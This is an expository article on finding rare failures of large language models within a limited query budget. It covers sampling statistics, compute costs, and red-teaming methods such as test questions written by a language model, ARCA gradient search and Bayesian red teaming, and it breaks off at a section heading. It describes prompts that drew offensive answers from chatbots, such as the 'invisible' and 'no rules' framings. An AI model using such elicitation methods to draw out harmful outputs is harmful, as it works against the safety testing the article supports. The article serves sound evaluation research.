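# Finding the failures of very large language models on a limited compute budget

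## How a language model is tested for failures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers, governments and outside researchers test these models for failures before and after release. A failure is an output that does not meet a criterion the tester has stated, such as a wrong answer, harmful advice or a reply that breaks the developer's rules. Deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail is called red teaming.

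No tester can try every input. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper (2024) called the range of possible inputs "beyond hyper-astronomically large". Red teams therefore search by rules of thumb and always miss some failures that nobody foresaw. Each run of the target model (the model under test) on one input is a query. Queries to a model with a hundred billion parameters or more are expensive, so testers have a query budget, the number of queries they can afford, which further limits their search.

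### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens; Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has about 160,000. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts well. They don't change after training, and everyone who uses the same version of the model uses the same weights.

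A language model produces each token with a forward pass, in which the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and carries these through a stack of layers, multiplying by parameters at each layer. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. In the basic scheme, an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes, plus about one for each token of any reasoning the model writes first.

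Up to the probabilities nothing is random, apart from small numerical effects in the hardware. Chance comes in with the pick. Under greedy sampling the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Most products instead draw the token at random according to its probability, with a setting called temperature to control how adventurous the draw is. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

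$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the program samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and as $T$ approaches zero the sampling becomes greedy, meaning the program always picks the most likely token.

A language model's answer is sampled from a probability distribution, so a prompt that gets a good answer once may get a bad one the next time. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, when they are not, and the first token of the model's answer is "No" with probability 0.9999 and "Yes" with probability 0.0001. About one user in 10,000 would be told "Yes", and the rest of that answer would probably defend the mistake, because each token depends on the ones before it. Errors can also start later in an answer. If each of 500 tokens had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing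 an error that later tokens don't correct, about one answer in 2,000 would go wrong.

### Total and active parameters

In a dense model, every forward pass uses every parameter. Many of the largest models now have a different design, the mixture of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes how it works. One part of each layer, the feed-forward network, gives way to $n$ smaller networks side by side, the experts $E_1, \ldots, E_n$. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the $k$ with the highest scores run. If $h$ is the list of numbers that stands for the token at that point and $g_i(h)$ the weight the router gives to expert $i$, the output is

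$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

The networks called "experts" need not correspond to subjects that a person would recognise. The model does not use most of them for any given token, which reduces the compute it needs. The parameters it does use for a token are called the active parameters.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that runs 16 of its 896 experts at a time. The company's model card lists 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version, in November. It has the same dimensions, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describe other recent mixture-of-experts models, and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the figures for Mixtral 8x7B, a small early example.

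| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| K2-Horizon-375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | about 13 billion | 28% |

Mixtral has eight experts per layer and runs two of them for each token. The six idle experts account for the difference between its 47 billion total parameters and the 13 billion it uses per token. Each expert, added up over all layers, therefore has a little under 6 billion parameters, and the parts that every token passes through have a little under 2 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Mixtral needs the computation of a 13-billion-parameter dense model and the memory of a 47-billion-parameter one. Memory use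 stays high because the router makes a new selection for every token and may select any expert. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run such models) for K3.

The compute a query needs scales with the model's active parameters, but "a hundred billion parameters" can refer to either the total or the active count. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has well over a hundred billion parameters in total, yet each token takes roughly as much compute as it would in a dense model with 13 billion. K3 exceeds a hundred billion in both total and active parameters.

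The rule is rough, but the active parameter count is a fair guide to computation for a test made of short prompts. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) warns that a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters do not necessarily need the same amount of computation. Its own count includes the whole table that turns tokens into numbers, although each token needs only one row of that table on input. The rule can fail with very long inputs, because most of the computation then goes into attention, the part of a layer that relates each token to earlier ones. At an input length of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it has more active parameters.

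### The three steps of a test

In every testing method, the tester obtains an input, runs the target model on it, and has a judge mark the output as a failure or a pass.

The input may come from a published list of questions, records of real use, a person trying to make the model fail, or another language model that writes tests. Most of the potential savings come from this step, because a tester who picks inputs well needs fewer of them.

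Running the model involves choices that change the result: the temperature, the wording around the question, any standing instructions, the length allowed for the answer, and how many answers to draw for each input. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It calls the full set of such procedures the evaluation protocol, and advises evaluators to weigh the number of inputs ("items") and answers per input ("trials") against their budget. The guide mostly covers capability tests and leaves out red teaming, but red teaming involves the same trade-off between more inputs and more answers per input.

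The judge can be a program that compares the output with a known answer, a person, or another language model with written criteria. Failures are easier to judge in aircraft safety testing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A computer can check this rule and measure how close the aircraft came to breaking it, and a search can then move towards the closer calls. There is no such formula for "harmful advice". A judge that gives only a pass or a fail also doesn't show how close an output came to failing, which is one reason some testers use graded scores and a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues,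 2026), for example, the judge scores each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counts as harmful. Judges also make mistakes, and according to the Network's guide, evaluators should check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Two ways for a failure to be rare

Suppose a model handles ordinary messages perfectly but nearly always invents a refund when a customer writes in a mixture of two particular languages and quotes an order number that begins with a zero. One message in ten thousand looks like that. A second model, the one from the example about medicines, answers an ordinary question wrongly one time in ten thousand.

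Both failures are rare, and in different places. Let $D(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ turns up in use, and $r(x)$ the probability that the model's answer to $x$ is a failure. The failure rate over inputs and outputs together is

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x D(x)\, r(x)$$

For the first model, $r(x)$ is close to one on a ten-thousandth of the inputs and zero on the rest. If the second model responds to other questions as it does to the one about medicines, its $r(x)$ is one in ten thousand on every input. The two sums are then almost equal, so a tester who draws inputs from ordinary use and samples one answer to each will see failures about as rarely in one model as in the other.

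To do better than that, a tester has to know which case applies. With the first model, the tester needs to choose better inputs, since an input that is safe once is always safe. With the second model, no input is better than another, so the tester needs either a great many answers or a way to make the bad ones more common and correct for that afterwards. Greedy sampling would hide the second model's failures completely, because "No" is always the most probable first token. The wrong answer about medicines is also easy to dismiss as a glitch, because it may not reappear in the next thousand tries, whereas the invented refund comes back each time the tester sends the message.

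Researchers have tended to study either variation between inputs or variation between the answers sampled for one input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) has the model always choose its most probable token, so whether a rare output occurs depends only on the input. Angell and colleagues fix the input and estimate $r(x)$ for it, because most safety tests vary the prompts but sample only one or a few answers to each. Real failures will often depend on both, with some prompts a hundred or a thousand times riskier than others and none of them certain to fail.

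A failure rate means little until the tester says which inputs it covers. The 2026 report AI 800-3 from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes the rate on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from the rate over the wider population of similar questions. Neither matches the rate among actual users unless the questions resemble what users send. Even a low rate matters when a model is widely used. A model that answers a million prompts a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer each time, will produce one harmful answer a day on average.

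### Finding, describing and measuring

"Testing for failures" covers three different jobs, and a method that is good at one can be useless for another.

A tester may only want to find some failures. Engineers of cars and aircraft call this falsification, which Corso and colleagues define as the search for any disturbance that makes the system break its specification. The tester can use any method, such as following hunches, copying old failures with small changes, or running an algorithm that searches for high scores from the judge. The search succeeds if it finds one confirmed failure. A stricter version looks for the most likely failure, the one with the highest $D(x)$, because a failure that users will run into deserves attention before one that needs a bizarre prompt.

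Describing failure modes is harder. A failure mode is a describable group of inputs on which the model fails for a common reason. "It invented a refund for this message" describes a single failure, whereas "it invents refunds when the message mixes these languages and the order number starts with a zero" describes a mode, which is far more useful to a developer. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, points out that sampling methods yield examples of failure without any high-level description of them. Getting from examples to a description takes several different failures, along with similar inputs on which the model did well, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the zero in the order number mattered. Many search methods provide neither. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*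 (2024), falsification tends to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

To measure a failure rate, the tester has to draw inputs from the stated distribution, or from another distribution whose relation to the stated one is known exactly, so that weights can correct the bias. The second method is called importance sampling. If a red team tries 200 prompts and 40 of them produce failures, this does not establish that the model's failure rate is 20%, because the team picked prompts that it expected to cause failures.

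*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that one method comes close to doing three tasks: finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure and estimating the probability of failure. A good estimate of that probability requires a picture of where the failures lie, so the tester finds failures along the way and can pick out the likeliest. The three tasks don't include putting the failures' common cause into words, which may be most of the work when the input is text.

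### What the tester can see

Methods also differ in how much access to the target model they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights, its activations (the numbers that pass between layers during a forward pass) and its gradients, which measure how much a chosen score would change if some number in the calculation changed slightly. Testers can use gradients to direct a search towards failures, rather than guessing repeatedly as they would with black-box access. The paper also describes outside-the-box access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

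*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists an intermediate form of access, in which the tester can see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens. These are very useful for studying rare outputs, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A tester can therefore calculate that a particular bad answer has a one in ten million chance of occurring without waiting for it to occur. The calculation covers only that exact wording, though, and a bad answer can be worded in countless ways.

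*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should accept, because it yields evidence about the system being audited and works for any kind of model. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues argue that an auditor should have more access than that. The two positions are compatible, since the first sets only a minimum.

With white-box access to a small neural network, engineers can sometimes verify a property mathematically from the weights. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Their definition of a black box includes any system too complex to reason about explicitly, even if every number in it is public. Testers may also lack the hardware to use white-box access. Anyone may download the weights of Kimi K3, but reading its activations requires machines that can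 run it.

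## What exhaustive testing costs

Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{52}$ prompts of ten tokens each. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to run. A thorough tester instead runs inputs drawn at random from the stated distribution until there are enough failures to estimate the failure rate. The number of queries this takes can be calculated with elementary statistics.

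### How many queries a failure rate needs

Suppose the true failure rate is $p$, and the tester sees $k$ failures in $n$ independent queries. The natural estimate of the rate is $k/n$. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error $r$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2} \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}$$

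where the approximation holds for small $p$. A failure rate of 0.00001 with a relative error of 10% therefore takes ten million queries. About 100 of them will be failures, and the precision depends on those 100, because the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ at any low rate. The other 9,999,900 queries are the price of finding them.

The 10% here is one standard error, so the estimate will be off by more than 10% about one time in three. A tester who wants 95% confidence of being within 10% needs nearly four times as many queries, or 38 million.

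Often the tester sees no failures at all. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 queries without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If a model answers a million prompts a day, the tester needs three million queries without a failure, or three days' worth of traffic, to rule out an average of more than one harmful answer a day with the same confidence.

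| Failure rate | Queries to estimate it within 10% | Clean queries to show the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

These numbers are optimistic because they hold only if the queries are independent and the judge makes no mistakes. A tester learns much less from ten thousand rewordings of one question than from ten thousand separate questions. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, the tester will get about a thousand false alarms for every real failure.

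### Half a million questions for one chatbot

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a chatbot that ran on DeepMind's Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The method needed only black-box access. The researchers also used Gopher to write the test questions, having it continue a list of questions to ask someone until they had 500,000 different ones, all of which they put to the chatbot. A smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on labelled conversations to recognise offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 failures, or 3.7% of the answers.

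About 2,600 questions would have been enough to estimate that rate within 10%. The researchers used hundreds of thousands so that the test-writing model would be more likely to cover topics it seldom picks. A large collection of failures is also easier to sort. An algorithm grouped the failing questions into 100 clusters by their wording, and some of the clusters pointed to a failure mode. For example, the chatbot tended to play along when asked to imagine a day without rules or consequences.

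The researchers reused these answers for a second test, which required no new queries. They used a program to search the answers for 13 consecutive words from Gopher's training data, and found matches in 1,709 of them.

In another test, the chatbot answered 100,000 questions designed to draw out home addresses. The program that checked the answers found one address, which looked made up, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the risk of valid addresses was low. By the formula above, finding zero real addresses in 100,000 answers is still consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 100,000 on questions of this kind. The program would also have missed any address outside the 20,000 cities on its list.

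The judge adds more uncertainty to the 3.7% than the sampling does. With 18,444 failures, the sampling error is under 1% of the estimate, but the judge agreed with the human labels on only 84.5% of its test examples. It also tended to label any opening message offensive, because the person who spoke first in its training data was usually trying to provoke the chatbot. Putting "Hello" in front of the test questions reduced the share labeled offensive by a factor of 3.5.

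Perez and colleagues also compared several ways of getting questions:

| Source of the questions | Offensive answers | Unique three-word sequences in the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters, prompted | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Smaller Gopher, 7 billion parameters, prompted | 4.3% | 79.3% |
| People paid to provoke a chatbot | 11.7% | 69.1% |
| Gopher after reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
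| Gopher after reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model generated questions that worked about as well as those from a model 40 times its size. Using the smaller model reduces the compute needed to generate questions, but testing each one still requires running the 280-billion-parameter target.

Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and here the test-writing model received a higher reward when the judge rated the chatbot's answer as more offensive. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original writing. With the weakest penalty, 42.3% of answers were offensive, so finding a failure took between two and three queries on average instead of 27. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. The failure count was high, but a developer would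 see one failure mode many times over. Researchers have since tried to build test-writing models that keep the high rate without the repetition. Without importance sampling weights, the 42.3% also can't be used to estimate how often users would see offensive answers.

### The bill for a rarer failure

A forward pass takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and token. For Gopher that is $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ operations per token. If a question and its answer together come to 50 tokens, one query takes $2.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations, and the 500,000 queries took

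$$2 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times 50 \times 500{,}000 = 1.4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations, not counting the work of writing the questions and judging the answers.

If a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs $10^{14}$ operations a second on this kind of work, roughly a tenth of its theoretical peak, the whole test takes 39 chip-hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices an H100 at $2.50 an hour, so the test costs about $100.

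If the chatbot had failed once in a million answers, finding the same 18,444 failures would have taken 18 billion queries, $5.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations and about $3.6 million. Finding 100 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 10%, would cost about $19,000, and finding one would cost about $200 on average. A well-funded developer could afford that for one criterion and one version of a chatbot that gives short answers. But developers have many criteria, they may want to test again whenever the model changes, and newer models write far more than 50 tokens per answer.

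### Searching for a failure directly

A tester can choose a rare failure and search for an input that produces it, rather than wait for it to turn up. In an aircraft test, the search can adjust a position or speed slightly to bring the aircraft closer to a collision. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". Inputs that produce the failure are also sparse, so most changes to a prompt don't show the tester what to try next.

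The safest way to choose a token for one position in the prompt is to try every token in the vocabulary. For K3, that takes 160,000 forward passes, and the best choice may change when the search changes another position.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) reduces the compute needed with an algorithm named ARCA. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of every possible token at once, then runs the model only on the most promising ones. This requires white-box access. In the experiments, ARCA used 32 gradient calculations and 32 exact checks to replace one token, and it stopped after 50 passes through the text if it had not succeeded.

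For an eight-token prompt and a fixed three-token output, a failed attempt involves 400 replacements, which require 12,800 gradient calculations and 12,800 checks. A gradient calculation takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the attempt uses roughly as much compute as 11,000 of the 50-token queries above on the same model. At the chatbot's failure rate of 3.7%, that many ordinary queries would produce about 400 failures, and searching would waste compute. If the failure rate were one in a million, they would most likely produce none, and searching starts to look attractive.

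Jones and colleagues tried ARCA on two small models, GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. In one experiment, for each of 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens, they searched for a prompt that would make the model produce exactly that comment. Most searches for three-token comments failed, though there may be no prompt that produces some of those comments under greedy sampling. The successful searches for three-token comments took 11.5 seconds on average on a single chip. Among the three-token comments that at least one search reached, ARCA succeeded on GPT-2 58% of the time, compared with 29% for the better of two older algorithms.

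Jones and colleagues say their method needs far less computation than training a model to write tests, as Perez and colleagues did, and can target rarer behaviour. That seems right when the tester can specify the failure exactly. But every new behaviour needs its own objective and its own searches, and many of the prompts in this experiment were gibberish that no user would type. Even after three million passes, an unsuccessful search proves little, because the algorithm may only have got stuck. Three million random queries without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate. The paper lists certifying that a model lacks a given failure as an unsolved problem.

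### What a test costs in 2026

Today's leading models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and many work as agents, which take a series of steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Both increase the number of tokens used per query. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes the average cost per task of its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests that includes agent work. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 and wrote 27,000 tokens per task at its highest reasoning setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score but cost $7.63 and wrote 78,000 tokens per task. On a separate set of coding tasks for agents, Astra cost $7.09 per task.

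Weaker models can be far cheaper. Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.18 per task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters, cost about $0.028 per task in a chart that the programmer Simon Willison discussed, though the chart was based on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index.

The table combines these prices with the sampling formulas. The first two rows use OpenAI's charge of $50 per million output tokens for Astra and leave out the much smaller charge for a short prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the sizes of their models. All these tests need only black-box access.

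| One query | Price | 300,000 clean queries, to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | 10 million queries, to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, 50 output tokens | $0.0025 | $750 | $25,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,000 output tokens | $0.05 | $15,000 | $500,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average index task | about $0.028 | $8,400 | $280,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, average index task | $0.18 | $54,000 | $1.8 million |
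| GPT-6 Astra, average index task | $3.26 | $980,000 | $33 million |
| Claude Fable 5.1, average index task | $7.63 | $2.3 million | $76 million |

A developer testing its own model pays for computation rather than list prices, so its bill would be lower. Any tester can also save money by choosing a lower reasoning setting. Astra's lowest setting costs $0.82 per index task, a quarter of the cost of its highest. But a model that reasons less may fail on different inputs, and testers would then learn little about the setting that users choose.

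In practice nobody runs agents ten million times to test them. Hugging Face reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or under $2 each. The runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with an average of 268 runs for each pairing of a model with a benchmark. Even if an agent never failed in 268 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1.1%.

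Repeating every run eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000. It would show how much an agent's results vary on the same task, and they can vary a lot. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. The repeats would add no new inputs, so they would not help find failures that depend on the input.

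A single evaluation can also be expensive. One run of a leading model through GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $1,300 for the judge. The software that controls how the agent uses its tools also affects the price. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and got 40% right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

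Researchers have shrunk the older question-and-answer benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, the smaller versions can run on a hundredth to a two-hundredth of the compute and still rank models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, compute falls only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Ranking models is also easier than finding rare failures. A hundred questions may be enough to separate good models from mediocre ones without including any input that triggers the failure that matters.

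### Falling prices and rising bills

Waiting for AI to get cheaper may not make the best models cheaper to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

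Both can be true, because the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation. Reaching the old score then costs a tenth of what it did before, while reaching the new one costs ten times the old score's original cost. Both trends are uncertain in size. The estimate for the best models rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the data on falling prices for software engineering are so sparse that they are compatible with no fall at all.

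Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gave a much wider range for the fall in price, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because they priced whole benchmark runs, whereas the earlier work priced tokens, and newer models use more tokens for the same test. They also left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

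Both trends appeared in the summer of 2026. In July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored within one point of Claude Fable 5, the leader in June, at about a third of the cost. Sol cost $1.04 per task, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. By September, Artificial Analysis had moved to harder tasks, and its figures imply that the same model cost about $2 per task. Benchmarks become less useful as models learn to solve them, and their harder replacements tend to need longer answers, so testing can become more expensive even when the model stays the same.

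Astra then arrived with token prices 2.5 times those of Sol, although it used fewer tokens and cost only about 60% more per task.

According to Cottier, thorough testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year when they first appear, but the same capabilities soon become cheap and widely available. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. A tester who waits for prices to fall may therefore get the results after many people have started using the capability.

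Waiting has another drawback. The price of reaching a given score falls mostly because new models reach it more cheaply, not because existing models get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found only one proprietary model in their data whose token prices had changed. A cheaper model with the same score as Fable 5 has its own failures, and testing it reveals little about where Fable 5 goes wrong. Open-weight models are an exception, since companies compete to run the same weights and better chips make them cheaper to run. If the cost of a query falls tenfold, the same budget can find failures that are ten times rarer.

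Falling prices help more with the models that write the questions and judge the answers than with the target model. A question writer or judge only has to be good enough for its job, and a fixed level of ability gets cheaper each year. In the test of Gopher, a question writer with a fortieth of the target's parameters was good enough. Queries to the target remain the expensive part, so a tester with a small budget gains most by making fewer of them.

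## Choosing each test from the results so far

An adaptive tester uses the results so far to choose the next input or small batch of inputs, so the query budget shifts towards regions where the target model fails. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, asked the Gopher chatbot half a million questions regardless of how it answered the first thousand. Adaptive testing saves queries when failures cluster, meaning that a failure on one input makes failures on similar inputs more likely. The four adaptive methods described here need only black-box access.

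### Three topics and 100 queries

Suppose a tester can ask a model 100 questions about cooking, tax and medicines. The model fails on 2% of cooking questions, 10% of tax questions and 30% of medicine questions, but the tester doesn't know this. On average, an even split would find 14 failures and asking only about medicines would find 30, but the tester first has to discover that the model fails most often on medicines.

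Trying regions with few results so far is called exploration, and digging where failures have already turned up is called exploitation. Every query spent on one is lost to the other. A simple plan is to ask the same number of questions on each topic, then spend whatever is left on the topic with the most failures:

| Questions per topic at the start | Queries left for the chosen topic | Chance of choosing the wrong topic | Failures found on average |
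|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94 | 41% | 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 14% | 23 |
| 20 | 40 | 5% | 20 |

With two questions per topic, the questions about medicines produce no failures about half the time, and the tester often spends the other 94 queries on the wrong topic. With twenty per topic, the tester nearly always chooses the right topic but has only 40 queries left to spend on it.

Most algorithms reconsider the choice as results come in. A common rule gives each topic a score called an upper confidence bound, or UCB:

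$$\text{UCB}_i = \hat p_i + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the share of queries on topic $i$ that the model has failed so far, $n_i$ is the number of queries on that topic, $N$ is the number on all topics, and $\beta$ controls the weight given to exploration. The next query goes to the topic with the highest score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, and the model has failed 18 of 60 medicine queries, one of 10 tax queries and none of 10 cooking queries. The scores are 0.435, 0.431 and 0.331, so the next query is about medicine. After a few more medicine queries, tax will have the highest score, even if the model keeps failing 30% of the medicine queries.

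How much to explore depends on what the tester wants to find. After ten cooking questions without a failure, the failure rate on cooking questions could still plausibly be as high as 26%. A tester who worries more about one dangerous cooking answer than about 20 similar mistakes on medicines should explore more than a tester who cares only about the number of failures found.

### Bayesian red teaming

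Real inputs rarely come sorted into topics, so an algorithm needs another way to tell which untested inputs resemble the ones that failed. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) applied an early solution, Bayesian red teaming, mostly to chatbots in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. It uses a surrogate, a model that takes little compute to run and predicts how the target model will do. The surrogate learns from the test results as they arrive, whereas other predictors are ready before testing starts.

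The tester begins with a pool of ready-made inputs, such as a million sentences from a language model. A small neural network turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. It runs the target model on a batch of inputs, which are random at first. The judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, and a score above zero counts as a failure.
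2. It fits a Gaussian process to all the scores so far. This statistical model gives every untested input a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty, which is small near tested inputs and large far away from them.
3. It picks the next batch from the inputs with the highest expected improvement.

For an input $u$, the expected improvement is

$$\text{EI}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(u) - \lambda\, g(u) - b,\; 0)\big]$$

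where $f(u)$ is the score the judge would give, $g(u)$ measures how repetitive the failures' wording would be if $u$ joined them, $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty, and $b$ is the best value so far. In working out $b$, the algorithm treats any score above zero as zero. Otherwise one extremely offensive answer would set a standard that ordinary failures couldn't meet.

This rule explores by favoring inputs whose scores are uncertain. For example, with no penalty and $b$ set to zero, an input with a predicted score of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has an expected improvement of 0.008. An input with a predicted score of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.084. The second input's predicted score is further from a failure, but its larger standard deviation means it could turn out far worse than predicted.

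A second version of the method also edits inputs. It picks a promising sentence from the pool and replaces a few words, using another Gaussian process to predict which replacements will help.

Lee and colleagues sent 20,000 queries to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, for each combination of method and input pool. The table gives the percentage of queries that produced offensive answers. For the sorted inputs column, a classifier ranked the inputs in each pool by how offensive they were, and the tester used the 20,000 most offensive.

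| Pool of inputs | Random | Sorted | Bayesian, from the pool | Bayesian, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million sentences from the model Bloom | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 39.1 |
| 500,000 sentences from the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2, 116,000 lines of small talk | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues, 63,000 lines | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue, 63,000 lines | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 65.2 |

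The Bayesian method beat random choice on every pool. Sorting is a tougher comparison. It uses no results from the target model, yet it beat Bayesian choice from the pool in three cases out of five. When the researchers also gave the Gaussian process the classifier's scores, it reached 52.5% on the OPT-66B pool, well ahead of sorting, but on the last three pools its lead was less than one percentage point.

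Sorting prompts by toxicity can also do worse than choosing them at random. In one test, each method had 10,000 queries to GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and the model had to continue a piece of text. Random prompts led to toxic text 34.1% of the time, compared with only 24.0% for the prompts with the highest toxicity scores. The Gaussian process used the same scores but could also learn from the results, and its prompts led to toxic text 59.1% of the time.

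Lee and colleagues also tested two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, with 5,000 queries per method. Choosing queries from the pool with the Bayesian method raised the share of offensive answers from 35.5% to 76.3% for one chatbot and from 10.7% to 40.4% for the other.

Some of these failures may be scoring errors, because the judge read the question and answer together and an offensive question could raise the score of a harmless answer. When the researchers removed offensive inputs from the Bloom pool and barred them from the edited tests, the rate for the best version of the method fell from 41.2% to 15.6%, still far above the 0.6% for random choice under the same rule.

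### Following errors through a knowledge base

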